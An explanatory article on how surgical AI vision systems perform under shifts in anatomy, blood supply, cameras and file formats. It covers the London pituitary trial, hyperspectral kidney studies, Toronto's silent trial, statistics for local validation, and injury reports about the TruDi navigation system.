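The system's design made it unlikely that this would harm the patient. The surgeon operated from the usual screen, and the outlines appeared on a second monitor only when someone pressed a foot pedal. The team used them while orienting themselves, just before opening the bone and the membrane behind it. At these steps surgeons also routinely use image guidance, which shows their position on a scan, and a Doppler probe, which detects blood flowing in an artery. Neither relies on the software's analysis of the video, so both can reveal a misplaced outline. Khan and colleagues describe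 the software at this stage as a training and educational tool, not a primary aid to decisions. This caution is sensible, since STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) reports that surgeons in a separate experiment accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions for an incision.

Khan and colleagues claim only to be the first to use pixel-by-pixel outlines in pituitary surgery, because another group had already used software that draws boxes. The brain tumour charity brainstrust points out that the AI did not perform the operation, and lists Google and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research among the funders.

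### What the London software learned from

TechSpot repeats a developer's statement that the software learned from hundreds of surgical videos. The paper reports 2,157 frames from 110 patients, all treated at the same London hospital. The developer's figure may include videos used for other parts of the project. Two trainee neurosurgeons outlined the anatomy, and a senior neurosurgeon checked a sample of their work.

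The researchers trained the network on 97 of the patients and tested it on the other 13.

| | Sella | Carotid arteries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labelled pixels that were right | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| Share of the structure's pixels found | 88.0% | 13.6% |
| IoU | 76.0% | 12.2% |
| Dice | 86.4% | 21.8% |

The software outlined the sella fairly well but missed most of the carotid arteries. The arteries are often hard to see in the video, so some of these errors would be hard for anyone to avoid. Khan and colleagues considered a Dice score of about 70% for the sella a reasonable minimum before the first operation, though they had not set a formal threshold in advance.

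*PitSurgRT* describes an earlier version with a lower IoU for the sella, 67.0%, but the 15 neurosurgeons who reviewed its results judged it accurate enough for live guidance in 89% of cases. A surgeon may need only the centre of the sella and a rough idea of its edges, which an IoU of 67% can provide. But the same score would be alarming if most of the mismatch were on the side next to an artery.

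After the test, the researchers retrained the network on all 110 patients, and they added each trial patient's video to the training data before making the next version. Using all the data probably improved the software, but it left none of the 110 patients for testing the version used in the operating room. The published scores are therefore for a similar, earlier version.

The display could also show a confidence score, such as "Sella: 92%". The software calculates this by averaging its probabilities over the pixels it has labelled as that structure, so missed pixels do not count. Suppose an artery covers 7,000 pixels and the software labels only 1,000 of them, with an average probability of 90%. The surgeon sees "90%" even though six-sevenths of the artery is unlabelled. Khan and colleagues state that the score reflects the model's confidence and does not directly measure accuracy, but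 a surgeon could easily mistake it for a measure of accuracy during an operation.

### Eight patients and four versions

The software ran in six of the eight operations. The other two were on the same day, when the computer failed to restart properly and the surgeons operated without the software. Between operating sessions, the researchers corrected faults, added the carotid arteries to the structures the network recognised, and retrained it.

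| Patient | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Sella only, with part of the label over a carotid artery |
| 2 and 3 | None | Computer failed before surgery |
| 4 | 2 | Sella accurate, only the centre of the bulge over the carotid artery outlined |
| 5 | 2.1 | Both satisfactory |
| 6 (two earlier operations) | 2.1 | Both only partly correct |
| 7 (tumour had returned) | 2.2 | Only the sella visible, and outlined correctly at its centre |
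| 8 (very large tumour) | 2.2 | Sella accurate, carotid arteries better than in the previous session |

The sixth patient is the clearest example of unusual anatomy causing errors. This patient had had earlier surgery, which removes bone and leaves scars. The version that had done well on the fifth patient was only partly right on the sixth, although the same surgeon performed both operations in the same session. Instruments also distorted the outlines when they covered part of the view, and the carotid outline sometimes flickered from frame to frame.

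The delay from camera to display was 50 to 100 milliseconds in testing, or about one to two and a half frames of video. Surgeons noticed a lag only in the sixth operation, after the computer had been running for a long time.

### Why one operation cannot establish accuracy

A good outcome for one patient is weak evidence that the software was right. Software that misplaced the outline in one operation in five would still have an 80% chance of placing it correctly for the first patient. The first outline was actually partly wrong, but the patient recovered well because a skilled surgeon was removing the tumour and had other ways to find the arteries. The patient's sight improved after the operation, and might well have improved as much without the software.

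The whole series is too small to show that the software is safe. None of the six patients had a complication linked to it, but the true rate could be as high as 39% (the upper 95% confidence limit). If the software contributed to an arterial injury in one patient in 100, there would still be a 94% chance of seeing no such injury in six operations. No single version ran in more than two patients, so we can't infer much about one version from the results of another.

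Reviewers scored the surgeon's technique from video without knowing which operations had used the software. The average score was 27.2 out of 30 in the six operations with the software and 28.6 in earlier operations. The researchers do not consider this a meaningful decline, which is reasonable given that two of the six patients were having repeat surgery, but the scores are not evidence of an improvement either.

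Simulated operations provide better evidence that the software can help. In *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery*, 19 neurosurgeons each removed a model tumour with and without the software, in random order and at least two weeks apart. Their average technical score was 17.3 without it and 19.8 with it. The 15 trainees improved from 16.6 to 19.2. The published averages imply that the four experts also improved, from about 20.0 to 22.0, although the paper describes their performance as stable and four people are too few to be sure. The surgeons also reported a higher workload with the software, which could matter more in a long operation on a real patient.

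The next stage is a larger series at the same hospital, with a target of 30 patients and completion expected in January 2029, according to Patient.info. If none of the 30 had a complication caused by the software, the upper limit on the true rate would fall to about 10%. That would still not show whether the software works elsewhere, because every training and test image so far has come from one hospital. The researchers could begin to test this without risk to patients by running one fixed version on recorded operations from other hospitals and comparing its outlines with those drawn by surgeons there.

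## Recognising organs when blood supply or surroundings change

Running the pituitary software on recordings from other hospitals would reveal errors caused by different cameras and patients. But tissue can also change within a single operation, when surgeons cut off its blood supply, cover it, or remove the organ beside it. Bin Qasim, Motta and colleagues tested a network that outlines organs in pigs (*Test-time augmentation with synthetic data addresses distribution shifts in spectral imaging*, 2024). Its Dice score was 73% for kidneys with a normal blood supply, but 5% after the researchers closed the vein that drains the kidney.

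### A spectrum for every pixel

The images came from a hyperspectral camera, which records many narrow bands of light instead of just red, green and blue. For each pixel in a 640 by 480 image, this one records 100 bands, from 500 nanometres (green) to about 1,000 nanometres (near-infrared). Each pixel's 100 values form its spectrum, which depends on how the tissue absorbs and scatters light. Software can therefore use the spectrum as well as the shape to tell organs apart, even if they look alike to the eye.

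The camera takes about seven seconds to record an image. Seidlitz, Sellner and colleagues (2024) write in *Handling Geometric Domain Shifts in Semantic Segmentation of Surgical RGB and Hyperspectral Images* that staff also have to switch off all other lights and close the blinds, because stray light distorts the spectrum. The research described here therefore mostly uses still images from open surgery.

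Blood strongly affects an organ's spectrum. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, absorbs different wavelengths with and without oxygen, and tissue containing more blood absorbs more light. The spectrum can therefore change within a minute if the organ's blood supply changes.

Before classifying a pixel, the software divides the pixel's value in each band by the total across all bands. This removes the effect of brighter or dimmer light but not the effect of blood, as an invented example with three bands illustrates.

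| | 650 nm | 750 nm | 850 nm | After division by the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy kidney | 30 | 35 | 35 | 30%, 35%, 35% |
| Healthy kidney in half the light | 15 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 30%, 35%, 35% |
| Kidney without fresh blood | 24 | 20 | 36 | 30%, 25%, 45% |

### Why surgeons clamp a kidney

In a partial nephrectomy, surgeons remove a tumour and keep the rest of the kidney, often clamping the artery that supplies the kidney. *Details and Updates From the Consensus Meeting on Anatomical Borders for ICG* explains that if the clamp does not fully stop the flow, bleeding can hide the tumour's edge, and the surgeon may leave some of the tumour behind. *The Role of Near-Infrared Fluorescence with Indocyanine Green in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy* puts the limit for clamping at about 25 minutes, after which the kidney may suffer permanent damage.

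Studier-Fischer, Bressan and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral characterization of intraoperative renal perfusion using hyperspectral imaging and artificial intelligence*, measured how closing each vessel changes oxygen saturation in pig kidneys. Bin Qasim and colleagues used the same four states and matched the three abnormal ones to situations in human surgery.

| State | Vessels closed | Oxygen saturation | Comparable situation |
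|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 70% | |
| Avascular | Artery and vein | 25% | Transplantation |
| Arterial ischaemia | Artery | 28% | Partial nephrectomy |
| Venous congestion | Vein | 13% | Clot or blocked join in the vein |

When the researchers closed the kidney's artery, the spectrum changed almost at once, but when they closed only the vein, it took about a minute and a half to settle. Closing one branch of the artery produced a sharply bounded area of low oxygen, so a single kidney can have two quite different spectra.

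### The 511 kidney images

Bin Qasim and colleagues collected 511 images of kidneys from 12 pigs. They took an existing network, trained on 506 images of 20 pigs with a normal blood supply to recognise 18 kinds of tissue, and kept its weights fixed. They used 341 of the kidney images, from seven pigs, to choose a setting for their remedy, and tested the remedy on the other 170, from five pigs.

| State | Images in the whole set | Dice, original image | Dice, altered image |
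|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 213 | 73% | |
| Avascular | 108 | 58% | 95% |
| Arterial ischaemia | 113 | 61% | 95% |
| Venous congestion | 77 | 5% | 23% |

With only five test pigs, the difference between 58% and 61% means little, and the two states have very similar spectra. The drop under venous congestion is much too large to dismiss in the same way.

The network can still recognise organs after some changes in blood supply. In four other pigs, the researchers clamped the aorta, the body's main artery, for 20 minutes. Oxygen fell in the colon, small bowel and liver, but the network's Dice scores for all three stayed close to 100%. Perhaps a liver without fresh blood still resembles a normal liver more than it resembles any other organ, whereas a congested kidney differs too much from a normal one.

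### Test-time augmentation

Test-time augmentation means altering an image when the software is in use, before the network classifies it. In the usual form, the software makes several versions, for example by flipping the image, and averages the network's predictions for them. Bin Qasim and colleagues' method makes only one altered image, so there are no predictions to combine. It averages real spectra with simulated ones instead:

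1. Before any operation, a computer simulates light passing through three layers of tissue. It varies the oxygen saturation from 0% to 100%, the share of blood from 0% to 30%, and other properties such as thickness and water content. This produces a library of 500,000 spectra.
2. For each pixel of the live image, the software finds the most similar simulated spectrum. The settings that produced that spectrum serve as an estimate of the pixel's oxygen and blood.
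3. If both estimates lie within the middle half of the values in the training images, the software leaves the pixel alone.
4. Otherwise, it finds the most similar spectrum among those with typical healthy values, and averages it with the real one.
5. The fixed network classifies the resulting image.

The kidney without fresh blood in the earlier example has a spectrum of 30%, 25% and 45%. If the closest healthy spectrum in the library is 32%, 35% and 33%, the network receives the average of the two, which is 31%, 30% and 39%. Averaging keeps part of the real spectrum because the simulation is not fully realistic. The simulated spectra also have no organ labels, so the information about which organ is shown has to come from the real image.

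For venous congestion, the method recovered 18 of the 68 percentage points lost, and the resulting Dice score of 23% is still too low to be useful. Bin Qasim and colleagues suggest that a congested kidney accumulates waste products that the simulation leaves out.

In the other two states, the method more than made up for the loss. Oddly, altered images of clamped kidneys scored 95%, while unaltered images of normal kidneys scored 73%. This may be because the method also removes ordinary variation between healthy kidneys. By definition, half of the healthy training pixels fall outside the middle half for oxygen alone, so the software must alter much healthy tissue too. If so, it would be fairer to compare the 95% with the score for normal kidneys altered in the same way.

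The method's main advantage is that it needs no retraining, which suits a field with so few images. It also did no harm in the aorta experiment, where the network's scores were about the same with and without it. But the researchers did not test it on partly blocked vessels, and they assume but do not show that it can run fast enough for live use. The altered image would also mislead anyone judging the blood supply, so the surgeon should see the original.

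### Organs without their usual neighbours

Surgeons also change an organ's surroundings when they cover the bowel with cloths, put their hands in the way, or remove other organs. This is a geometric shift, in which the organ's tissue may be unchanged but the rest of the image differs from the training images.

In *Semantic segmentation of surgical hyperspectral images under geometric domain shifts*, Sellner, Seidlitz and colleagues (2023) studied organ recognition in changed surroundings, using 600 images from 33 pigs. They photographed organs with everything else covered by cloth, and organs partly hidden by gloved hands. Physically removing organs would have required too many animals, so they edited images to replace one organ with black or with pixels from the background. Seidlitz and colleagues extended the work a year later.

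On ordinary scenes, the network had an average Dice score of 86% with hyperspectral images and 83% with colour images. In the worst unfamiliar scenes, the scores fell to about 47% and 45%, relative drops of 45% and 46%. The researchers were surprised that the 100 bands in the hyperspectral images did so little to prevent the drop.

This appears to happen because the network relies on an organ's surroundings. Seidlitz and colleagues also tested networks that classify each pixel by its spectrum alone, and these lost no accuracy when organs were isolated or removed. They were less accurate on ordinary scenes, however, so the surroundings help when they are familiar. Removing a neighbouring organ affected the gallbladder most. The liver makes up 84% of the gallbladder's border on average, and the gallbladder's Dice score fell by 63% when the researchers edited out the liver.

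In a remedy called organ transplantation, software cuts an organ out of one training image and pastes it, with its label, into another, so a stomach may appear beside a lung. The network can then no longer identify an organ by its neighbours and has to learn the organ's own spectrum and texture.

Depending on the scene, this raised the Dice score by 9% to 90% relative to its earlier value for hyperspectral images, and by 9% to 67% for colour images. On the real photographs of isolated and partly hidden organs, the network did about as well as on ordinary scenes. Its accuracy on ordinary scenes also rose slightly. The method also outperformed every alternative the researchers tried, including blacking out random rectangles, which may mainly train a network to handle images with black rectangles in them.

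The result for real photographs is fairly convincing, because the researchers did not use them to tune the method. The result for removed organs is weaker, because a black patch lacks the blood and raw surface that a real removal leaves, and the neighbouring organs do not slide into the gap. Pasted organs also keep their shape, whereas real organs change shape when a surgeon lifts or stretches them. Seidlitz and colleagues expect these changes in shape to matter more in keyhole surgery, which they did not test.

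The network in the kidney study had already been trained with organ transplantation, but this practice with unusual surroundings did not prepare it for changes in blood supply, and it scored 5% on congested kidneys.

### Tests in humans

A hospital cannot clamp a patient's kidney just to collect training images, so in *Xeno-learning*, Sellner, Studier-Fischer and colleagues (2026) tried to use findings about blood supply in animals to improve software for humans. Their database holds 14,013 hyperspectral images of pigs, rats and 230 patients from Heidelberg University Hospital.

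A network trained on pigs had a 43% lower Dice score on human organs, because the same organ has a different spectrum in each species. But when the kidney loses its blood supply, its spectrum changes in a similar way in all three species, with a drop near 750 nanometres. The researchers therefore transferred only the change in the spectrum, not the pig's spectrum itself.

For pairs of images, one of a normal pig kidney and one of a kidney with a poor supply, the software learns a formula that turns the first kind of spectrum into the second:

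t(s) = Ws + b

Here s is the list of 100 values for a pixel, W is a grid of 100 by 100 numbers, and b is a list of 100 more. During training, the software applies one of these formulas to the healthy kidneys in the human images and mixes the result with the original:

new spectrum = (1 − λ)s + λt(s)

It picks λ at random between 0 and 1, so the network trains on both mild and severe changes. In the three-band example, the pig's kidney lost 10 percentage points at 750 nanometres and gained 10 at 850. If a healthy human kidney has a spectrum of 34%, 33% and 33%, applying the full change gives 34%, 23% and 43%. With λ at 0.5, half the change is applied, and the network trains on 34%, 28% and 38%.

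The resulting network outlined human kidneys substantially better than one trained without these changes, especially when oxygen was low. The researchers tested it on kidneys that were poorly supplied with blood during surgery, such as transplantation. This is good evidence that the idea works in humans as well as pigs, although all the patients came from one hospital and the network's average Dice score for normal organs was only 78% in humans, compared with 91% in pigs.

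The network trained on human images and took only the effect of a poor blood supply from animals. *AI learns from animals*, the German Cancer Research Center's (DKFZ) announcement of the study, therefore goes too far in saying that the method could make surgery safer "without relying on human training data".

The human study changed the training images and used no simulated spectra at the time of use, so it does not test the 2024 method. It trained every network with organ transplantation augmentation, but does not report how much this contributed to the results in humans.

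Surgeons often inject indocyanine green, the dye used in CLASSICA, to check whether blood still reaches clamped tissue. The dye also changes the tissue's spectrum, so the images can differ from those used in training. In pigs, training with changes learned from another species raised the liver's Dice score by 96 percentage points, so without that training the network must have missed nearly the whole liver. For ethical reasons, the researchers could not record images of patients injected with the dye.

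### Using the change as a signal

Software that checks blood supply has to detect the shift between training and live images. *Spectral imaging enables contrast agent–free real-time ischemia monitoring in laparoscopic surgery* (Ayala, Adler and colleagues, 2023) describes a 16-band camera for keyhole surgery that records 25 images a second. The researchers used it in ten patients having partial nephrectomy. Kidney spectra differed more between patients than between clamped and unclamped kidneys, so they trained new networks for each patient on a few seconds of video recorded before clamping. The software then measured how much later images of the kidney differed from that video.

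The median AUC for telling clamped from unclamped kidneys was 100%, but the mean was 90%, so the method must have done badly in at least one patient. The method tracked a marked region through the video, so it did not have to find the kidney in each new frame. Organ-recognition software might similarly outline the kidney before the clamp closes and then track it. None of these studies tried this, and it would not help if a hand covered the kidney and the tracking failed.

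A surgeon knows when a clamp goes on and can expect the software to become less reliable. A clot in the vein of a newly transplanted kidney comes without that warning, and it produces a state similar to the one in which the pig network performed worst. The images still contain signs of the blockage, however. Studier-Fischer and colleagues trained a separate classifier to distinguish normal kidneys, kidneys with a blocked artery and kidneys with a blocked vein, with a balanced accuracy of 97.8% in pigs.

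## Testing a system on a hospital's own images

Most of the results so far come from developers who tested their own software, often on patients from their own hospitals. A hospital considering buying the software needs to know how often it will be wrong with the hospital's own cameras, patients and surgeons. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the shortage of such local evidence as a major gap in knowledge. To get this evidence, the hospital has to run its own test before any surgeon relies on the software's answers.

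### Comparing the intended use with local practice

A hospital can reject some systems without running them. The maker's instructions should state what the software is for, which patients it suits and which equipment it works with. Staff can compare this with their own records of camera models, processor settings, image file formats, patients' ages and earlier operations. If the software identifies implants, they should also check whether it covers the designs their patients have.

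Staff should also check which patients the published studies left out. In the London pituitary trial, Khan and colleagues excluded patients who had had repeat surgery in the previous six months or who needed a non-standard approach, so the results do not apply to them. Gallbladder studies likewise include few badly inflamed cases. Yet these cases lead to most bile duct injuries, according to *The digital scalpel*, a 2026 article.

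The difficulty of an operation can greatly affect a system's accuracy. *Artificial intelligence for phase recognition in complex laparoscopic cholecystectomy* describes software that recognises the stage of a gallbladder operation. Its developers trained and tested it on 371 videos from five hospitals. It was right 92% of the time in the simplest operations and 81% in the most complex. A hospital that mainly treats emergencies can therefore expect accuracy below the published average of 89%.

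Published results also go out of date. Yapıcı reviewed 150 publications on AI for joint replacement and could confirm in only 7 that researchers had tested the software on patients treated after the training period.

Before the test starts, the hospital should write down the lowest sensitivity and specificity it will accept. It needs both minimums because CLASSICA's base model would have met a minimum sensitivity of 75% despite having a specificity of only 40%.

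### Running the software silently

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the software analyses images of current patients, but nobody treating them sees its answers, so a wrong answer cannot mislead the surgeon. Researchers later compare the answers with the diagnoses. The images include the blur, bleeding and odd angles that developers often remove from their datasets.

Software can analyze surgical video using a copy of the camera signal. Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues (2022) evaluated such a system at an early stage in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*. Cosma and colleagues report that it ran in three gallbladder operations without showing its predictions to the surgeon. Three operations can reveal a crash or a long delay but are far too few to measure accuracy.

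A silent trial still needs approval. In the British project reported in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, hospital managers could approve the work as a service evaluation because the outputs were hidden. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* states that in the United States the ethics board must also decide whether the software counts as a medical device. The guide calls for stress tests before clinicians use the answers, with images that contain severe metal artefacts or anatomy absent from training. These tests are useful because a short trial may include no such images.

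There is no standard way to run a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 studies published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer described checking the software's outputs against what clinicians found in the same setting. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), one of the reviewers says the lack of guidance is concerning. Without a shared standard, two hospitals can both report a successful silent trial even if only one checked the outputs thoroughly.

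A silent trial also cannot show how surgeons would react to the software. A surgeon warned that the camera is moving might hold it still, and one shown a wrong outline might believe it.

### A silent trial in Toronto

*The silent trial* (2022) describes how a team in Toronto tested software for kidney ultrasound. Some infants have a swollen kidney because urine does not drain properly. Many recover without treatment, but others need surgery to relieve an obstruction. The software was meant to use their scans to tell the two groups apart.

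The team trained the software on 1,643 kidney images from 294 children and set the threshold for a sensitivity of about 90%, because missing an obstruction would be particularly harmful. From August to December 2020, researchers then ran it on new patients while the clinic treated them as usual. The table gives the results for the version that used only images.

| Test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
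|---|---|---|---|
| Images held back from the original set | 90% | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, after correcting the file format | 84% | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 92% | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the software labelled all 523 kidney images as obstructed, including the 387 that showed no obstruction. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, so a hospital that looked only at sensitivity would have thought the software had improved.

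The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEG files, which discard some fine detail to save space, and the new ones were PNG files, which keep every pixel unchanged. That difference in detail would not normally make a network put every image in the same class, so a cruder difference, such as pixel values on another scale, may have been responsible. Saving the new images as JPEG files before classifying them raised the AUC from 50% to 84%.

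The threshold was still wrong after the file format was corrected. The software raised about 286 false alarms among the 387 unobstructed kidneys, when it would have raised about 120 at its original specificity of 69%. The ranking had mostly recovered, but the scores were too high for a threshold chosen on the old images.

The team needed new patients for a fair test because it had used the first trial's patients to find the fault and had added them to the training data. The second silent trial had 711 kidney images from 202 children. The software detected about 74 of the 75 obstructed kidneys but also raised about 305 false alarms, so only about one alarm in five was correct. That might be acceptable if an alarm leads to another scan, but not if it leads to an operation.

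The 75 obstructed images came from only 28 children, so the result is less certain than if each image had come from a different child. The label is also imperfect, because the team counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. The test therefore partly measures how well the software predicts the surgeons' decisions. If a child had unnecessary surgery, software that correctly classified the kidney as unobstructed would be marked wrong.

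### Labelling and counting every case

The people who label the test cases should not see the software's answers, which could influence their labels. Cosma and colleagues recommend that several experienced reviewers label the images separately, settle their disagreements by a stated procedure, and report how often they disagreed. For cancer, the hospital should base the label on the final pathology result where there is one. For an implant, it can use the package stickers from the first operation or the markings on the removed part.

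The test should include every consecutive eligible patient. If staff choose the cases, they may leave out those with poor images or an uncertain diagnosis, which are the cases most likely to cause errors. Cosma and colleagues say testers should keep the software and threshold fixed throughout, and report any case where the video wasn't recorded or the software didn't produce an answer.

Overall accuracy can hide very poor results in a small group. Cosma and colleagues describe software that was 94.4% accurate when used to look for the bile duct in 499 short clips recorded with fluorescent dye.

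| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bile duct in the clip | 465 | 3 |
| No bile duct in the clip | 6 | 25 |

The software was wrong in 25 of the 31 clips without a bile duct. A program that ignored the image and reported a duct in every clip would have been right 93.8% of the time, barely less often than the software.

A hospital should report errors separately for each camera, disease and kind of anatomy. In Toronto's second silent trial, sensitivity was 96% on Philips ultrasound machines, 97% on Toshiba and 100% on Samsung. This suggests that the software was not missing many obstructions on just one make. But only 17 obstructed images came from Samsung machines, and detecting all 17 is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 82%.

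Abstentions and unusable images should be counted separately. Suppose 60 patients with cancer enter a test. Four have unusable images, the software abstains on six, and it detects cancer in 45 of the other 50. Its sensitivity is 90% on the images it classifies, but it correctly identifies only 75% of the patients with cancer. A surgeon can use the first figure to judge how far to trust a given answer, and the hospital can use the second to judge how often the software will help. The hospital also needs a plan for the ten patients without an answer, because "no answer" must not be recorded as "benign".

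### Choosing a threshold on one group and testing it on another

If the maker's threshold gives too many false alarms, the hospital may want to change it, provided the maker and the regulator allow this. It then needs two groups of patients, one for choosing the new threshold and another for measuring sensitivity and specificity at that threshold.

Setting the threshold and testing it on the same patients makes the result look too good. Suppose the first group has 20 patients with cancer and the hospital wants a sensitivity of 90%. It sets the threshold just above the second-lowest cancer score, so the software detects 18 of the 20 and the sensitivity in this group is bound to be 90%. If the two lowest scores happened to be unusually high, the threshold will be too high for later patients and the software will miss more than 10% of their cancers. The hospital can only discover this by testing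 the threshold on the second group.

All images from one patient should stay in the same group, because splitting them between groups spoiled the Sendai bowel results. Putting earlier patients in the first group and later ones in the second is better than dividing patients at random, because it also tests whether the threshold still works on later patients.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the software detects 45 of 50 cancers in the second group. The observed sensitivity is 90%, but another 50 patients might give a different result. The Wilson interval is a range of true sensitivities that are reasonably compatible with the data. If p is the observed sensitivity and n is the number of cancers, the 95% interval is

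(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. With p = 0.9 and n = 50, this is (0.938 ± 0.092) / 1.077, which runs from 79% to 96%. The software might therefore miss one cancer in 25 or more than one in five.

The table gives the interval for the same observed sensitivity in tests of different sizes. The last column assumes that one patient in ten has cancer.

| Cancers in the test | Detected | 95% interval for sensitivity | Patients needed |
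|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% | 200 |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | 500 |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% | 2,000 |

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of cancers in the test, not the total number of patients or images. Halving the width of its confidence interval takes roughly four times as many cancers. A hospital that tested 500 patients, ten of them with cancer, could estimate specificity well but would have only a very rough estimate of sensitivity.

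Dividing the cases by camera widens the intervals further. If the software detected 29 of 30 cancers with one camera and 16 of 20 with another, the intervals would be 83% to 99% and 58% to 92%. The second camera may be a problem, but the difference could also be due to chance. The hospital should collect more cases from that camera before trusting or rejecting it.

A system that makes no errors in a test may still make them in use. If the true error rate is r, the chance of 60 correct answers in a row is (1 − r)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when r is 4.9%, so a perfect result in 60 cases is still consistent with a true error rate as high as about one in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates this upper limit, giving 5% here. To bring the limit down to 1%, the hospital would need about 300 cases without an error.

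Cosma and colleagues describe software that judged the critical view of safety live in 40 planned gallbladder operations. It recognised the view in 33 of the 34 operations in which the surgeon reported reaching it, and correctly withheld confirmation in the other six. The reported sensitivity is 97% and the specificity 100%. The Wilson interval for sensitivity runs from 85% to 99.5%, but the interval for specificity starts at 61%. Wrongly confirming the view is the more dangerous error, because the surgeon may then cut, and only six of the operations could have revealed it.

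A hospital with too few cases of a rare disease can pool results with hospitals that use the same equipment and software version. It can also check its own cases for gross failures. Even a small test would have exposed the first Toronto failure, because the software labeled every kidney as obstructed.

### After a camera, software or implant catalogue changes

A test's results apply only to the software version and equipment used in it. The hospital should therefore record every change to the classifier, the camera, its processor and the program that saves the images. An IT department might change a detail such as the file format, which caused the trouble in Toronto, without telling the surgeons.

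When the maker updates the classifier, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same stored images and examine every case in which the answers differ. Comparing overall accuracy is not enough, because two versions can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. Local retraining needs the same check, and it may improve accuracy only slightly. In Hirosaki, it raised accuracy on lesion patches from 37% to 42%.

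Stored images can't show how the classifier will perform with a new camera, because the old camera recorded them. Staff can record a test object or a piece of removed tissue with both cameras and compare the classifier's scores. If the scores differ, staff should stop using the classifier's answers until a new silent trial has shown whether the threshold still works. The same applies when a technician changes the processor's sharpness or contrast settings.

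When a manufacturer launches a new stem, the classifier cannot name it until the developers add it to the classifier's list, even if the hospital's X-rays otherwise look the same. These errors would be rare at first, because most new implants last for years, and would become more common as the implants wear out. The hospital should assign someone to compare the classifier's list with current catalogues. After the developers add a design, staff should retest the old designs too, because retraining can change the answers for all of them.

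A short check before each operation can catch simpler faults, such as a failed restart. Khan and colleagues checked that their system started, received the video, drew the outlines, responded to the foot pedal and kept up with the camera. A check like this cannot show whether an outline is in the right place.

Between tests, the hospital can monitor how often the software gives each answer, how often it abstains, and how long it takes. In the earlier invented example, the share of "malignant" answers would rise from 23% to 55% with the brighter camera and fall to about 7% with the dimmer one. Staff could notice either change within days.

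To measure accuracy, the hospital has to compare the software's answers with the correct ones, which come later from pathology or implant records. Tracking the share of images that get each answer is not enough. The share labeled cancer might rise because the hospital has begun to treat more patients with cancer. It can also stay the same while accuracy falls, if the software misses ten more cancers and raises ten more false alarms.

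A hospital's pathology records are often incomplete. Once surgeons rely on a classifier, they may stop taking samples from growths that it labels benign. Pathologists then see its false alarms but not the cancers it missed, so the classifier looks more accurate than it is. One remedy is to send a random sample of the "benign" cases to pathology, where this is safe and patients agree. The sample has to be fairly large. If 2% of "benign" labels are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no missed cancers.

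Implant records may also lack confirmation of the software's answer. If the surgeon removes the implant, its markings can confirm or correct that answer. But if the patient decides against surgery or goes to another hospital, the first hospital may never learn whether the answer was right.

Little is known about how well hospitals do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many publications that recommend clear ownership and reporting of clinical AI, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire it.

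### TruDi and the limits of injury reports

When hospitals do not measure a system's accuracy, injury reports may be the only sign that something is wrong. Such reports can establish little, as shown by the case of the TruDi Navigation System, which surgeons use to locate their instruments inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. In 2021 Acclarent, then owned by Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system, which had been on sale for about three years.

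*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation reprinted by Tuoi Tre News, examined reports on TruDi sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before the change, the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards, it received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people from late 2021 to November 2025. In most cases, the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked fluid from around the brain, and two allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

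The two stroke patients sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One also alleges that Acclarent had aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations, which Reuters could not verify, and both cases were still in progress in February 2026. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link between the injuries and either the navigation system or its AI. It also says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

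No one has established that the AI injured anyone. The FDA warns that the reports it receives often lack detail, that several can be about the same incident, and that reports alone cannot establish blame.

The increase from 8 reports to 100 is also hard to interpret because Reuters doesn't say how many operations used TruDi. The yearly number of reports rose about ninefold, from about 2.7 (8 in three years) to about 25 (100 in roughly four years). If surgeons had used TruDi in 10,000 operations before the change and 125,000 after it, the rate would have been 8 per 10,000 both times. If use had stayed the same, the increase would be alarming. News coverage and lawsuits can also prompt people to report problems they would otherwise have ignored.

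No one has shown that TruDi failed because a patient's images differed from its training images. Acclarent says the machine learning identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most of the reported errors concerned the position of an instrument. Navigation systems generally find that position by tracking the instrument and aligning the patient with a scan, and a poor alignment can make the system show the instrument in the wrong place even without any AI. The new software might still have interfered with the navigation, as the lawsuits suggest, but an investigator would need the scans, the tracking records and the software version to find out.

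According to at least 16 public reports, Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the other reports to how data was displayed. Medtronic was reviewing its own product, but it had access to details that the public reports lacked.

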